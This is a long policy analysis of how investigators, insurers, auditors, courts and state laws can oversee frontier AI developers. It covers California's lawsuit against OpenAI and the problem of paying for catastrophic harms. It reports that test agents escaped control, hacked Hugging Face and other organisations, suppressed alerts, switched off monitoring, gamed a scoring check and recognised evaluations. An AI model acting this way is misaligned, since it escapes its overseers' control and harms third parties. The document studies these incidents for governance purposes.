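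Public investigators can demand documents before anyone sues. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries into the incident by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and, separately, the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. California has served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, and has since sued OpenAI. These inquiries are the best support for the view that several authorities can find out more than a single one could, because a company that satisfied one investigator could still face questions from the others. However, they all started after OpenAI made the incident public.

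An insurer can question a developer before agreeing to cover it, and may be able to refuse a claim if the answers were false. That gives the developer a good reason to be honest, but the person filling in the form can report only what they know. An inspection would reveal more if the insurer could search test records and talk to junior staff.

Insurers also have few past AI losses to learn from. The April break-ins would not have appeared in their claims data, because the two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed them. *OpenAI admits its AI models have learned to cheat* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that insurers are still asking who pays when an AI system misbehaves.

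Professional bodies would learn of problems from their members, who are often the first to see them. Some of OpenAI's staff saw the agents reach the internet in May. They might have told a licensing board if there had been one and they had realised how serious the problem was. Many employees also sign agreements not to reveal company information, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October probably made others more cautious about what they disclose. A professional code would help most if it named the kinds of event that engineers must report, such as a model reaching the internet without permission, so that they did not have to judge the importance of each one.

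Auditors get whatever access their contract allows. METR's experience suggests that the contract should let them choose the period under review, search the full records, and publish without the developer's consent except where disclosure would be dangerous. A developer that can pick among auditors has little reason to agree to all three terms unless the law requires it.

### What developers must disclose by law

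California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

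The definition of an incident is narrow. Most of its categories require an injury, a death or a catastrophe. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The July break-in arguably qualifies, since OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, not deception, but the false police tip almost certainly does not.

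The incident reports that the state receives under SB 53 are also confidential. It will publish anonymised summaries from 2027, but other overseers, such as an insurer pricing a developer's policy, could not use them to look up that company's incidents.

The act's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protections do not cover disclosures to journalists, professional associations or outside evaluators such as METR, and they may not cover engineers in other parts of the company at all.

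Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and as of early December 2026 it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The act will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and will create an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee those developers. It leaves whistleblower protection to New York's general employment law.

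Herbosch (2026) writes in Lawfare's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the EU's AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not cover future ones. Constantin notes that the European rules may not cover the internal model OpenAI blames. About 5 per cent of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public, and the rest ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. An incident involving only unreleased models would be a harder case, and developers run many of their riskiest tests on those models.

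Reporting laws, like the insurer's form, cannot reveal incidents that the developer has not noticed. A 72-hour limit that starts at discovery would not have shortened the three months before Anthropic's discovery. Requiring developers to search their test records regularly would have helped more.

### Access for evaluators, and models that recognise tests

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. This would be a big improvement on METR's six days, because an evaluator who was already inside in May might have heard about the message board from the team that found it.

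So far there is little public evidence of evaluators working on these terms. Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing in October, still describe the access as a commitment, and METR's account of its August investigation remains the most detailed public description of what an outsider has been able to see. Employee-level access may also reveal less than expected, since some of OpenAI's own leaders did not know about the message board. Its value depends on whether evaluators can search records from teams other than the one hosting them, and whether the company can end the arrangement after a disagreement.

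Even complete access to a model may not show how it will behave outside a test. OpenAI found that its agents spent days in July trying to satisfy a scoring check they had read about online, though OpenAI's version of the test did not include it. In November, OpenAI reported that its newer GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed an incident from its own testing, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 had but more often described the scenario as a test. When both changes appear together, an evaluator cannot easily tell whether the models have become safer or better at detecting tests.

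This strengthens the critics' case in one respect. If staged tests become less reliable, evaluators will need records of what models do in ordinary use, which only the developer and its customers have. Evidence from victims and whistleblowers will also become more valuable, because recognising a test doesn't help a model hide damage it has already done to other people's computers.

### Evidence that would settle the question

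California's lawsuit may provide the first real comparison. If the state obtains documents with important facts that OpenAI and METR left out, such as who decided to continue the test in June and what they knew, that would be good evidence that a court can find things out for itself. If the documents mostly repeat the August reports, the critics' position will look stronger, although OpenAI may have disclosed everything important the first time. A settlement that kept the evidence secret would leave the question open.

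A full investigation of the kind METR has proposed would also help. According to The Decoder, investigators would trace the agents' misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects this could take weeks or months and would need deep access.

The most direct test would be for a public body to plant realistic but harmless examples of incidents among millions of a developer's transcripts. It could then compare what an auditor, an insurer's inspector and the developer's own staff found, and how long each took. Repeating the test with different levels of access would show how much each additional right helped. The results would resolve much of the argument about how much auditors and insurers miss, but would not show whether employees would speak up or whether a court could overcome a claim of trade secrecy.

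## Who has the legal right to act against a developer

Someone who discovers that an AI developer is running a dangerous test may have no legal right to act. American courts mostly hear cases from people who have already been harmed, and professional bodies, insurers and auditors have only the powers that contracts and statutes give them. State attorneys general have the widest right to act early, so early action depends heavily on how much of that power Congress lets them keep.

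### Why a risk rarely gets anyone into court

To sue in federal court, a person must show that they have suffered or will soon suffer a concrete injury, that the defendant probably caused it, and that the court can probably remedy it. The Supreme Court applied this test strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals after comparing only their names. It sent 1,853 of these people's reports to other businesses during the period at issue. The Court held, by five votes to four, that only those 1,853 people could claim damages for the company's careless procedures, because the other 6,332 had faced only a risk that TransUnion would send out their reports.

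Justice Brett Kavanaugh gave the example of a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely. She was in danger, but she cannot sue because she was not harmed. By the same reasoning, people cannot claim damages for a reckless AI test that leaves them unhurt, even if it nearly caused a disaster.

The Court left more room for injunctions, which a person may seek to prevent a harm that is sufficiently imminent and substantial. But that standard can be hard to meet. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, media organisations and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their conversations with people abroad. The majority held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that this one depended on five uncertain steps, including unpredictable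 choices by officials and judges. Someone who feared an AI-assisted pandemic would have a similar problem, because the harm would occur only if the developer released the model, a criminal got past its safeguards, made the pathogen and spread it, and the disease reached the person suing.

The groups in *Clapper* had also spent money to keep their conversations private. The Court refused to count this as an injury because they had chosen to spend it guarding against a danger that might never arrive. If a hospital bought extra defences against rogue AI agents, the Court would probably not count that spending as an injury either. Arguing that nobody else could sue would not help the hospital, because the Court does not accept that as a reason to find standing.

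Kavanaugh defended these limits by arguing that private plaintiffs do not answer to the public, so the executive branch should decide how aggressively to enforce the law. This is a good argument where officials have rules to enforce, but it is less reassuring for frontier AI, where Congress has given them very few.

State courts can set their own, looser standing rules, but tort law normally requires an actual injury for a negligence claim, so nobody can bring one over a near miss. Hugging Face could probably meet both the standing and injury requirements, since OpenAI's agents did break into its systems. But it would be suing over its own losses and could settle whenever it chose.

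### California's case against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, while assuring the public that it tested them securely and under constant oversight. Bonta says the company removed protections during training and testing, broke its own internal policies, and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. He calls the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

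California's case against OpenAI goes well beyond the Hugging Face hack. According to the state, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

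Bonta relies on two old, general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including misleading the public. Public nuisance law covers activities that unreasonably interfere with something the whole community is entitled to, such as safety or the use of a road. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who depends on a computer network, and that the public should not have to pay for protection against them.

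California's attorney general wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the conduct. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state also seeks damages, but the complaint's title lists penalties instead. This difference matters because the state can win penalties without proving that anyone lost money.

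OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. Anthropic has had similar incidents, which supports his point about the industry but is a weak defence for OpenAI.

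The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has cooperated. California served a subpoena at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), about seven weeks before it sued. Bonta says OpenAI has answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively.

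The deception claim looks easier to win, because a judge can compare OpenAI's assurances with its conduct without deciding how safe an AI test ought to be. The nuisance claim raises that question, and courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint that they knew was dangerous, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment over opioids.

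### Why a state can sue when citizens cannot

California law authorises the state's attorney general to sue on the public's behalf, so Bonta did not have to show that OpenAI had injured him. A private person can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property through the practice in question, and over a public nuisance only if it harmed them in some special way. The Florida Attorney General's Office relied on a comparable power to act in the public interest when it sued OpenAI in June.

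An elected attorney general is accountable to voters, which answers Kavanaugh's objection to private enforcers. Elections may also tempt attorneys general to choose famous defendants or drop unpopular cases. There are many attorneys general, however, so a developer cannot rely on one being indifferent. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states filed separately, but they used the same lawyers and their filings shared long identical passages.

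Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX four days before California filed its own lawsuit. Their case will show how far citizens can get without the state. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on warnings of catastrophe from the companies' own executives. The non-profits want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems as of 12 November, and from letting AI conduct research into better AI on its own. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds their evidence of safety problems substantial but thinks this injunction will be much harder to win.

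The groups' choice of a state court makes sense. California's Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can sue under the Unfair Competition Law if it diverted staff time to countering a practice that threatened its existing mission. In *Clapper*, the US Supreme Court refused to accept similar spending as grounds to sue. But the right to bring a case does not make the remedy more reasonable, and a freeze on all frontier AI development is the kind of order that Fuller thought judges should not make.

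People who want faster AI may find it easier to get into federal court than people who fear a catastrophe. AI users in Florida and California have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They say the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable. The users may still lose, but a few dollars of lost value is a familiar kind of financial injury, whereas a small chance of dying in a catastrophe usually does not count as an injury for standing.

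### What the other centres are allowed to do

Professional bodies, insurers and auditors don't need legal standing for most of what they do, because they act outside court. They are limited instead because they lack authority over the developer itself.

| Centre | What it can do now | What it cannot do | What a statute would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional association | Reprimand, suspend or expel its own members | Discipline non-members or the company | Compulsory licences, and a rule that a licensed engineer must approve each release |
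| Insurer | Use the rights in its policy, such as inspecting, charging more, cancelling cover or refusing a claim | Give orders to a developer that it does not insure, or go beyond the policy | Compulsory cover, with a duty to tell a regulator when cover ends |
| Auditor | Withhold its certificate, and publish its reasons if the contract allows | Stop a release | A ban on release without a certificate, and a right to publish |

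Each of these statutes would give a private body a near-veto over a developer's business, and American courts are wary of that. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority can expel brokers, but in 2024 a federal appeals court held that it probably could not expel one firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. A law that let an auditor or insurer block an AI release would probably need a similar review by a public official. The private body could still act first by warning of a problem and refusing its approval, but the government would make the final decision.

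Congress or a state could add a simpler option to any of these by passing a statute that lets a professional body, insurer or auditor with evidence of imminent danger ask a court to stop a developer for a short time. The developer could answer the evidence, and the judge would decide whether the danger was real enough to justify the stop. This would be slower than a regulator's order, but it would not depend on a single official's willingness to act.

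### Contracts that keep customers out of court

Harmed customers may have given up the right to sue when they opened an account. OpenAI's terms for American consumers have included an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator, and a ban on class actions. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode a California rule against such bans. A customer who has lost $20 will rarely bring a case alone. Since arbitration is usually private, insurers and other victims learn nothing from it.

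Developers' terms also commonly limit their liability, often to roughly what the customer paid. Courts generally refuse to apply these limits to deliberate wrongdoing, and many refuse to apply them to gross negligence. Courts are less willing to set the limits aside for business customers, because judges assume that companies can negotiate.

Neither kind of clause binds people who did not agree to it, so people hurt by an AI-assisted attack could still sue. The clauses do not bind the government either. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court let a federal agency take an employer to court even though the employee had agreed to arbitrate. These contracts therefore mainly limit customers' claims over everyday harm and have very little effect on claims over a catastrophe.

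### The fight over pre-emption

Congress can displace state law altogether, and has been debating whether to do so for AI. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes opposition from labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats. Obernolte and Trahan followed the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which would pre-empt state law more narrowly but permanently.

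Barmann notes that by mid-November Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law, even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported a bill. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could lead to a federal standard.

The White House has tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and threatened some states' broadband grants. The privacy group EPIC has fought each federal move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Its legal position is sound, because only Congress can pre-empt state law or give an agency the power to do so. But a state that fears losing a grant or a lawsuit may weaken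 its own law, which would give the president much of what he wanted.

Companies are challenging state laws too. In December 2025 xAI asked a federal court to block a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The company calls the law unconstitutional because it would expose trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI sued days before the law took effect and could easily point to an imminent injury, since the law was about to regulate it directly. The people such laws protect can seldom show an injury as easily. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* treats a separate dispute over Colorado's AI law as the test case for state power.

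The best argument for pre-emption is that a developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. Fifty sets of audits would also use up scarce experts without a proportionate gain in safety. Opponents reply that pre-emption would replace existing protections with untested federal ones, since the states have acted while Congress has not.

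Federal pre-emption of state law can be partial. A federal minimum that states could exceed would keep many centres of oversight while giving developers a common starting point, whereas a federal maximum would prevent states from correcting federal mistakes. The case for a maximum is reasonable for the format of reports but poor for lawsuits under general law. California's suit against OpenAI would probably survive the FRONTIER Act because nuisance and unfair competition law apply to every business.

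### Wider rights to sue, and the risk of weak suits

California could let any resident enforce its AI safety act in state court, which only the attorney general can do now. In February 2026 a private watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking the act, and the company denied it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). The watchdog could publish its accusation but could not ask a judge to rule on it. A federal right to sue would be narrower than a state one, because *TransUnion* would still require each plaintiff to show a concrete harm.

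Business groups object that wide standing mostly produces bad cases. The Institute for Legal Reform (2022), part of the US Chamber of Commerce, urges companies to resist "no-injury" suits in state as well as federal courts. California's history partly supports this objection. Until 2004, anyone could sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law without having lost anything, and some law firms used the law to extract settlements from car repair shops and other small businesses over trivial breaches. Voters then required plaintiffs to have suffered a loss themselves.

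AI developers can defend themselves far better than a repair shop can, so nuisance settlements are less of a worry. A more serious risk is that a weak, badly argued case could set a precedent that hampers later suits by attorneys general. Environmental laws reduce that risk by requiring citizens to notify officials before suing, usually 60 days ahead. A similar rule for AI could also deny damages to uninjured plaintiffs, which would remove most of the profit from a weak claim.

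Public nuisance law needs no new statute and leaves the decision to sue with officials, but it is so vague that a developer can't easily tell in advance which tests a judge will find unreasonable. It works better as a backstop for reckless conduct than as the ordinary way to regulate testing.

Rewards for whistleblowers are more promising. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue in its name and usually keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. The Supreme Court accepted in 2000 that such a person has standing, because the government has in effect handed over part of its claim. A statute that fined developers for hiding dangerous incidents could work the same way. The people most likely to have the evidence could then sue, and officials could ask the court to dismiss cases that looked weak. Rewards might still tempt an employee to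 let a problem grow before reporting it, so the statute should pay more for early reports.

The European Union limits weak suits by restricting who can bring them. Under its Representative Actions Directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act, governments approve consumer organisations in advance. An approved organisation can ask a court to stop a breach without proving that any consumer has lost money, and the losing side normally pays the legal costs. This is a better compromise than either American extreme. But these organisations can act only for consumers, so they could not use the directive to sue over an attack whose only victim was another company.

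## Whether anyone can pay for the largest harms

A person with standing and good evidence can win a case against an AI developer and still collect only part of the damages. The leading developers are rich enough to pay for most harms that have reached court so far. They could not fully pay for a disaster that cost more than they own, and insurers sell far too little cover to make up the difference.

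### When a worthwhile precaution doesn't pay

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer can pay at most $100 billion, and each year there is a 0.1 per cent chance that its models cause a disaster costing $2 trillion. Society's expected loss is $2 billion a year, but the developer's is only $100 million, because it cannot lose more than it has.

Suppose a precaution costing $500 million a year would halve the risk. It would save society $1 billion a year but the developer only $50 million, so a developer that cared only about money would skip it. A court applying Learned Hand's test would call that negligent, but the verdict still couldn't cost the developer more than $100 billion.

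The $100 billion is a realistic sum for a leading developer to have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If a disaster bankrupted Anthropic, its suppliers would probably claim alongside the victims, who might then get much less than $131 billion.

One reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Gabriel Weil's summary of his proposals, replied that the prospect of bankruptcy would be deterrent enough. But the example already includes the full cost of bankruptcy. A 0.1 per cent chance of losing $100 billion justifies spending at most $100 million a year, even on a precaution that eliminated the risk. Executives may fear ruin, or their own deaths, more than this sum implies, but that fear helps only if they believe the disaster could happen.

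Another reader suggested making everyone who contributed to a disaster liable for all of it, so that victims could collect from whoever had money. Weil answered that this would increase the money available less than tenfold. In the example, five companies of the same size could together pay $500 billion, a quarter of the loss.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's own solution, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, is to charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens. He would have courts award punitive damages, which come on top of compensation and are usually meant to punish and deter. Courts would award them when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done enormous harm. In his example, a system struggles to recruit patients for a risky drug trial and manipulates people into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The developer would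 compensate them and also pay for the risk that a similar system might one day deceive its users on a far larger scale.

In the example above, $1.9 billion of society's $2 billion expected loss falls outside what the developer could pay. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year of a smaller related case. Dividing $1.9 billion by 0.05 gives punitive damages of $38 billion per case. The developer's expected loss would then be $2 billion a year, the same as society's. If the $500 million precaution halved the chance of both the smaller case and the disaster, it would save the developer $1 billion a year, so the developer would buy it.

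The rule works only if smaller cases are much more common than catastrophes. The table keeps the other numbers the same.

| Smaller cases per catastrophe | How often one arises | Punitive damages needed per case | Could the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About once a year | $1.9 billion | Yes |
| 50 | 5% chance a year | $38 billion | Yes |
| 10 | 1% chance a year | $190 billion | No |

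The developer could afford the necessary damages only if smaller cases were at least 19 times as common as the disaster.

Recent experience suggests that near misses in hacking are frequent. CSIS cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute that OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. But a near miss counts for Weil's purposes only if it hurts somebody who then sues, and two of the organisations that Claude models broke into had not noticed the break-ins. For engineered pandemics, there might be no smaller cases. If warnings prove rare, Weil would consider requiring a public agency's approval, as is required for new medicines, which is close to what supporters of a single regulator want.

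A developer might also learn to prevent the smaller cases without making the catastrophe any less likely. If it spent $100 million on a filter that halved the small, visible failures but did nothing to prevent the disaster, it would save $950 million a year in expected punitive damages and leave the public almost as exposed as before. Weil acknowledges this danger. He would award punitive damages only where the cheapest way to prevent more of the small harms would also reduce the large risk, and would set the amount by how closely reductions in the two are linked. That rule is sensible, but the court would have to estimate this link as well.

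### What a court could estimate, and what it could award

A judge or jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened. If the court in the example put the yearly chance at 0.01 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, the award would fall from $38 billion to $3.8 billion. At 1 per cent, it would rise to $380 billion. Errors of this size are quite possible. Nuclear insurers and the American government once differed fifty-fold in their estimates of the chance of a serious reactor accident, even though they had a physical machine to study. Weil wants AI safety researchers to develop better methods of estimating these risks.

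Existing law is also an obstacle, because American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change this. A statute would also warn developers in advance, whereas a court can announce its rule only after someone is hurt.

But a statute could not remove the constitutional limits. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the smaller case had done $10 million of harm, an award of $38 billion would be 3,800 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. It allowed juries to consider potential harm, but only harm the person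 suing might have suffered. Nearly all the risk that Weil wants to charge for falls on other people, so this ruling may be the most serious legal problem with his proposal. A legislature might avoid this problem by charging developers a fee in advance, as Trout once suggested for large training runs.

Insurance rules make the proposal even harder to combine with private oversight. Many states, including California and New York, bar insurers from paying punitive damages, on the theory that wrongdoers should bear the punishment themselves. These bans preserve the developer's incentive to be careful. But Weil also wants developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities grow, so that they need a cautious insurer's agreement before training or releasing a model. An insurer that could never owe the $38 billion would base its price and conditions only on ordinary compensation,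 and would have little reason to look for signs of a catastrophe.

### Insurers and the businesses that use AI

Most news about insurers withdrawing from AI concerns businesses that use it, such as a hospital with a diagnostic model or a shop with a chatbot. Many of these businesses are already insured under their general policies, because those policies predate generative AI and don't mention it.

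Insurers are preparing to change that. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued three exclusions for generative AI that became available in January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes what each one removes from a general liability policy:

- Form CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.
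- Form CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- Form CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the part of the policy that covers a business's products and completed work.

More than 60 insurance groups have applied to state regulators to use AI exclusions, according to CSIS. They include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine, W.R. Berkley, Great American and Fairfax. The Information, a technology news site, reported in April that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of such requests. Berkley's wording is the broadest. It excludes any claim involving the "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose cover for a claim that wrongly accuses it of using AI.

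Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not require it to, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two leading scholars of insurance law, argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, noting that insurers are already paying some AI claims under existing policies. But Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that the applications are probably a prelude to using the exclusions. The Insurance Services Office is also considering new exclusions for AI agents.

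Insurers have good reason to be nervous about AI losses, because they may all arrive together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $100 million, and will hardly ever see more than 140, so it can set aside roughly the right amount. If the losses instead all come from a single fault in an AI model that every business uses, the average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other.

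Specialist insurers have begun to sell small amounts of the cover that others are removing. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million per customer for AI errors and regulatory breaches. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, offers up to $50 million and requires customers to pass outside tests every quarter. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Testudo, which began selling in January 2026, covers lawsuits over a business's use of generative AI. The quarterly tests are an example of an insurer regulating its customers, but they have little bearing on how a frontier model is trained.

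Some of this cover is also unavailable to the businesses that most need it. AXA XL, another large insurer, covers companies that develop or run their own generative models but excludes those that only use a service such as ChatGPT. The insurer can inspect how a customer builds a model, but a customer that uses OpenAI's model knows little more about it than the insurer does.

### What a frontier developer can buy

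Developers differ because a single claim against one of them could reach billions. The table compares the two kinds of customer.

| | Frontier developer | Business that uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Typical claims | Copyright, deaths linked to chatbots, damage done by its own agents | Wrong advice to a customer, biased hiring, a mistaken diagnosis |
| Known cover | Reportedly up to $300 million for OpenAI | Existing general policies, plus $25 million to $50 million from specialists |
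| Insurers' main worry | One enormous loss | Thousands of losses from one faulty model |
| Who bears the rest | The developer's shareholders, then the victims | The business, then its customers |

OpenAI's $300 million, which the Financial Times reported in October 2025, would pay for 0.015 per cent of the $2 trillion disaster. Trout's proposed mutual would have to supply nearly seven times as much. An ordinary commercial dispute has already cost a developer more than $300 million, since Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

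Both companies have reportedly considered insuring themselves through captives, which are insurers they would own. This may save tax and simplify the accounting, but the money still comes from the developer, so a captive doesn't help victims whose losses exceed what the developer owns.

Developers also use contracts to leave losses with their customers. They promise to defend business customers against some copyright claims, but not against claims for deaths, discrimination or AI-assisted fraud. CSIS finds that even large companies have so far accepted terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because there are so few developers to choose from. This limits the useful pressure that businesses might otherwise put on developers by demanding better terms when they lose their own insurance.

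In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warns investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Individual insurers may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe, and so, potentially, may "the insurance industry in the aggregate", according to a passage Nolan (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic has also promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit, which adds to what it might owe.

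Companies list every danger they can think of in such documents, partly so that shareholders cannot later claim they were not warned. The passage is therefore weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence about the insurance market, because Anthropic buys insurance and its account matches what sellers say. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, has said the industry does not yet have enough capacity for developers of frontier models.

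### Four proposals from CSIS

Gregory Allen's September 2026 paper for CSIS proposes four government interventions to make AI easier to insure. The fourth is to license independent verification organisations. Fathom, which promotes these organisations, paid for the research.

The first is a national database of AI incidents, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily and anonymously, in return for some protection from enforcement. American pilots already report near misses on similar terms, tens of thousands of times a year. A statute would require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. This looks like the most useful of the four, because insurers cannot price losses they never hear about, and even sceptics such as Schwarcz and Wolff want something like it. But CSIS would shield the compulsory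 reports from discovery in lawsuits, so people suing a developer could not obtain reports that might prove their case.

The second proposal would bring state insurance commissioners and federal agencies together before the new exclusions become standard. They would recommend how broad an exclusion should be, identify which losses businesses can no longer insure, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London imposed a similar requirement for cyberattacks from 2019. Some insurers responded by excluding cyberattacks, but customers at least learned this before they had a claim. The proposal would cost little and need no new law, though it would help businesses that use AI far more than it would restrain developers.

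Third, Congress would prepare a public backstop, a promise that the government will pay for catastrophic losses above a set amount. Fourth, licensed verifiers would test against common standards, which CSIS argues would let insurers see whether a customer's precautions were real. Better inspection would help with everyday errors, but it cannot by itself create enough capital to cover a $2 trillion loss, which only the backstop addresses.

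### A public backstop and the care it might remove

CSIS proposes a layered backstop like the one the Price-Anderson Act created for nuclear power. Private insurance would pay about the first $500 million, an industry-funded pool would pay the next few tens of billions, and the government would pay the rest. CSIS takes these figures from an industry report whose authors include researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI.

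If the pool held $30 billion, the government would pay more than 98 per cent of the cost of the $2 trillion disaster. It could probably find the money, since Congress committed over $4 trillion to pandemic relief in 2020 and 2021. Victims would be much better off than if they had to divide up a bankrupt developer's assets.

The danger is moral hazard, and its extent depends on whether the developer would still lose its own $100 billion. If the developer had to pay everything it owned before the government paid anything, the backstop would barely change its incentives, because it could not have paid the other $1.9 trillion anyway. But the law might cap developers' liability where the public money begins, as Price-Anderson does for nuclear operators. If six developers shared the $30 billion pool equally, the one that caused the disaster would then lose at most $5.5 billion, counting the first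 layer as its own money. Its expected loss would fall from $100 million a year to $5.5 million, and the precaution that halves the risk would save it less than $3 million a year.

Weil opposes such a cap for this reason. He thinks a cap makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims, whereas he wants it to prevent catastrophes. He also points out that nuclear operators got their cap together with detailed safety rules, and that nobody yet knows how to write equivalent rules for frontier AI.

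A federal backstop can make developers less careful from the day Congress passes it, even if the disaster never comes and the government pays nothing. CSIS argues that the backstop would cost nothing in that case, but it also warns of evidence that America's terrorism insurance scheme has created moral hazard. It would delay the backstop until there is better data on losses.
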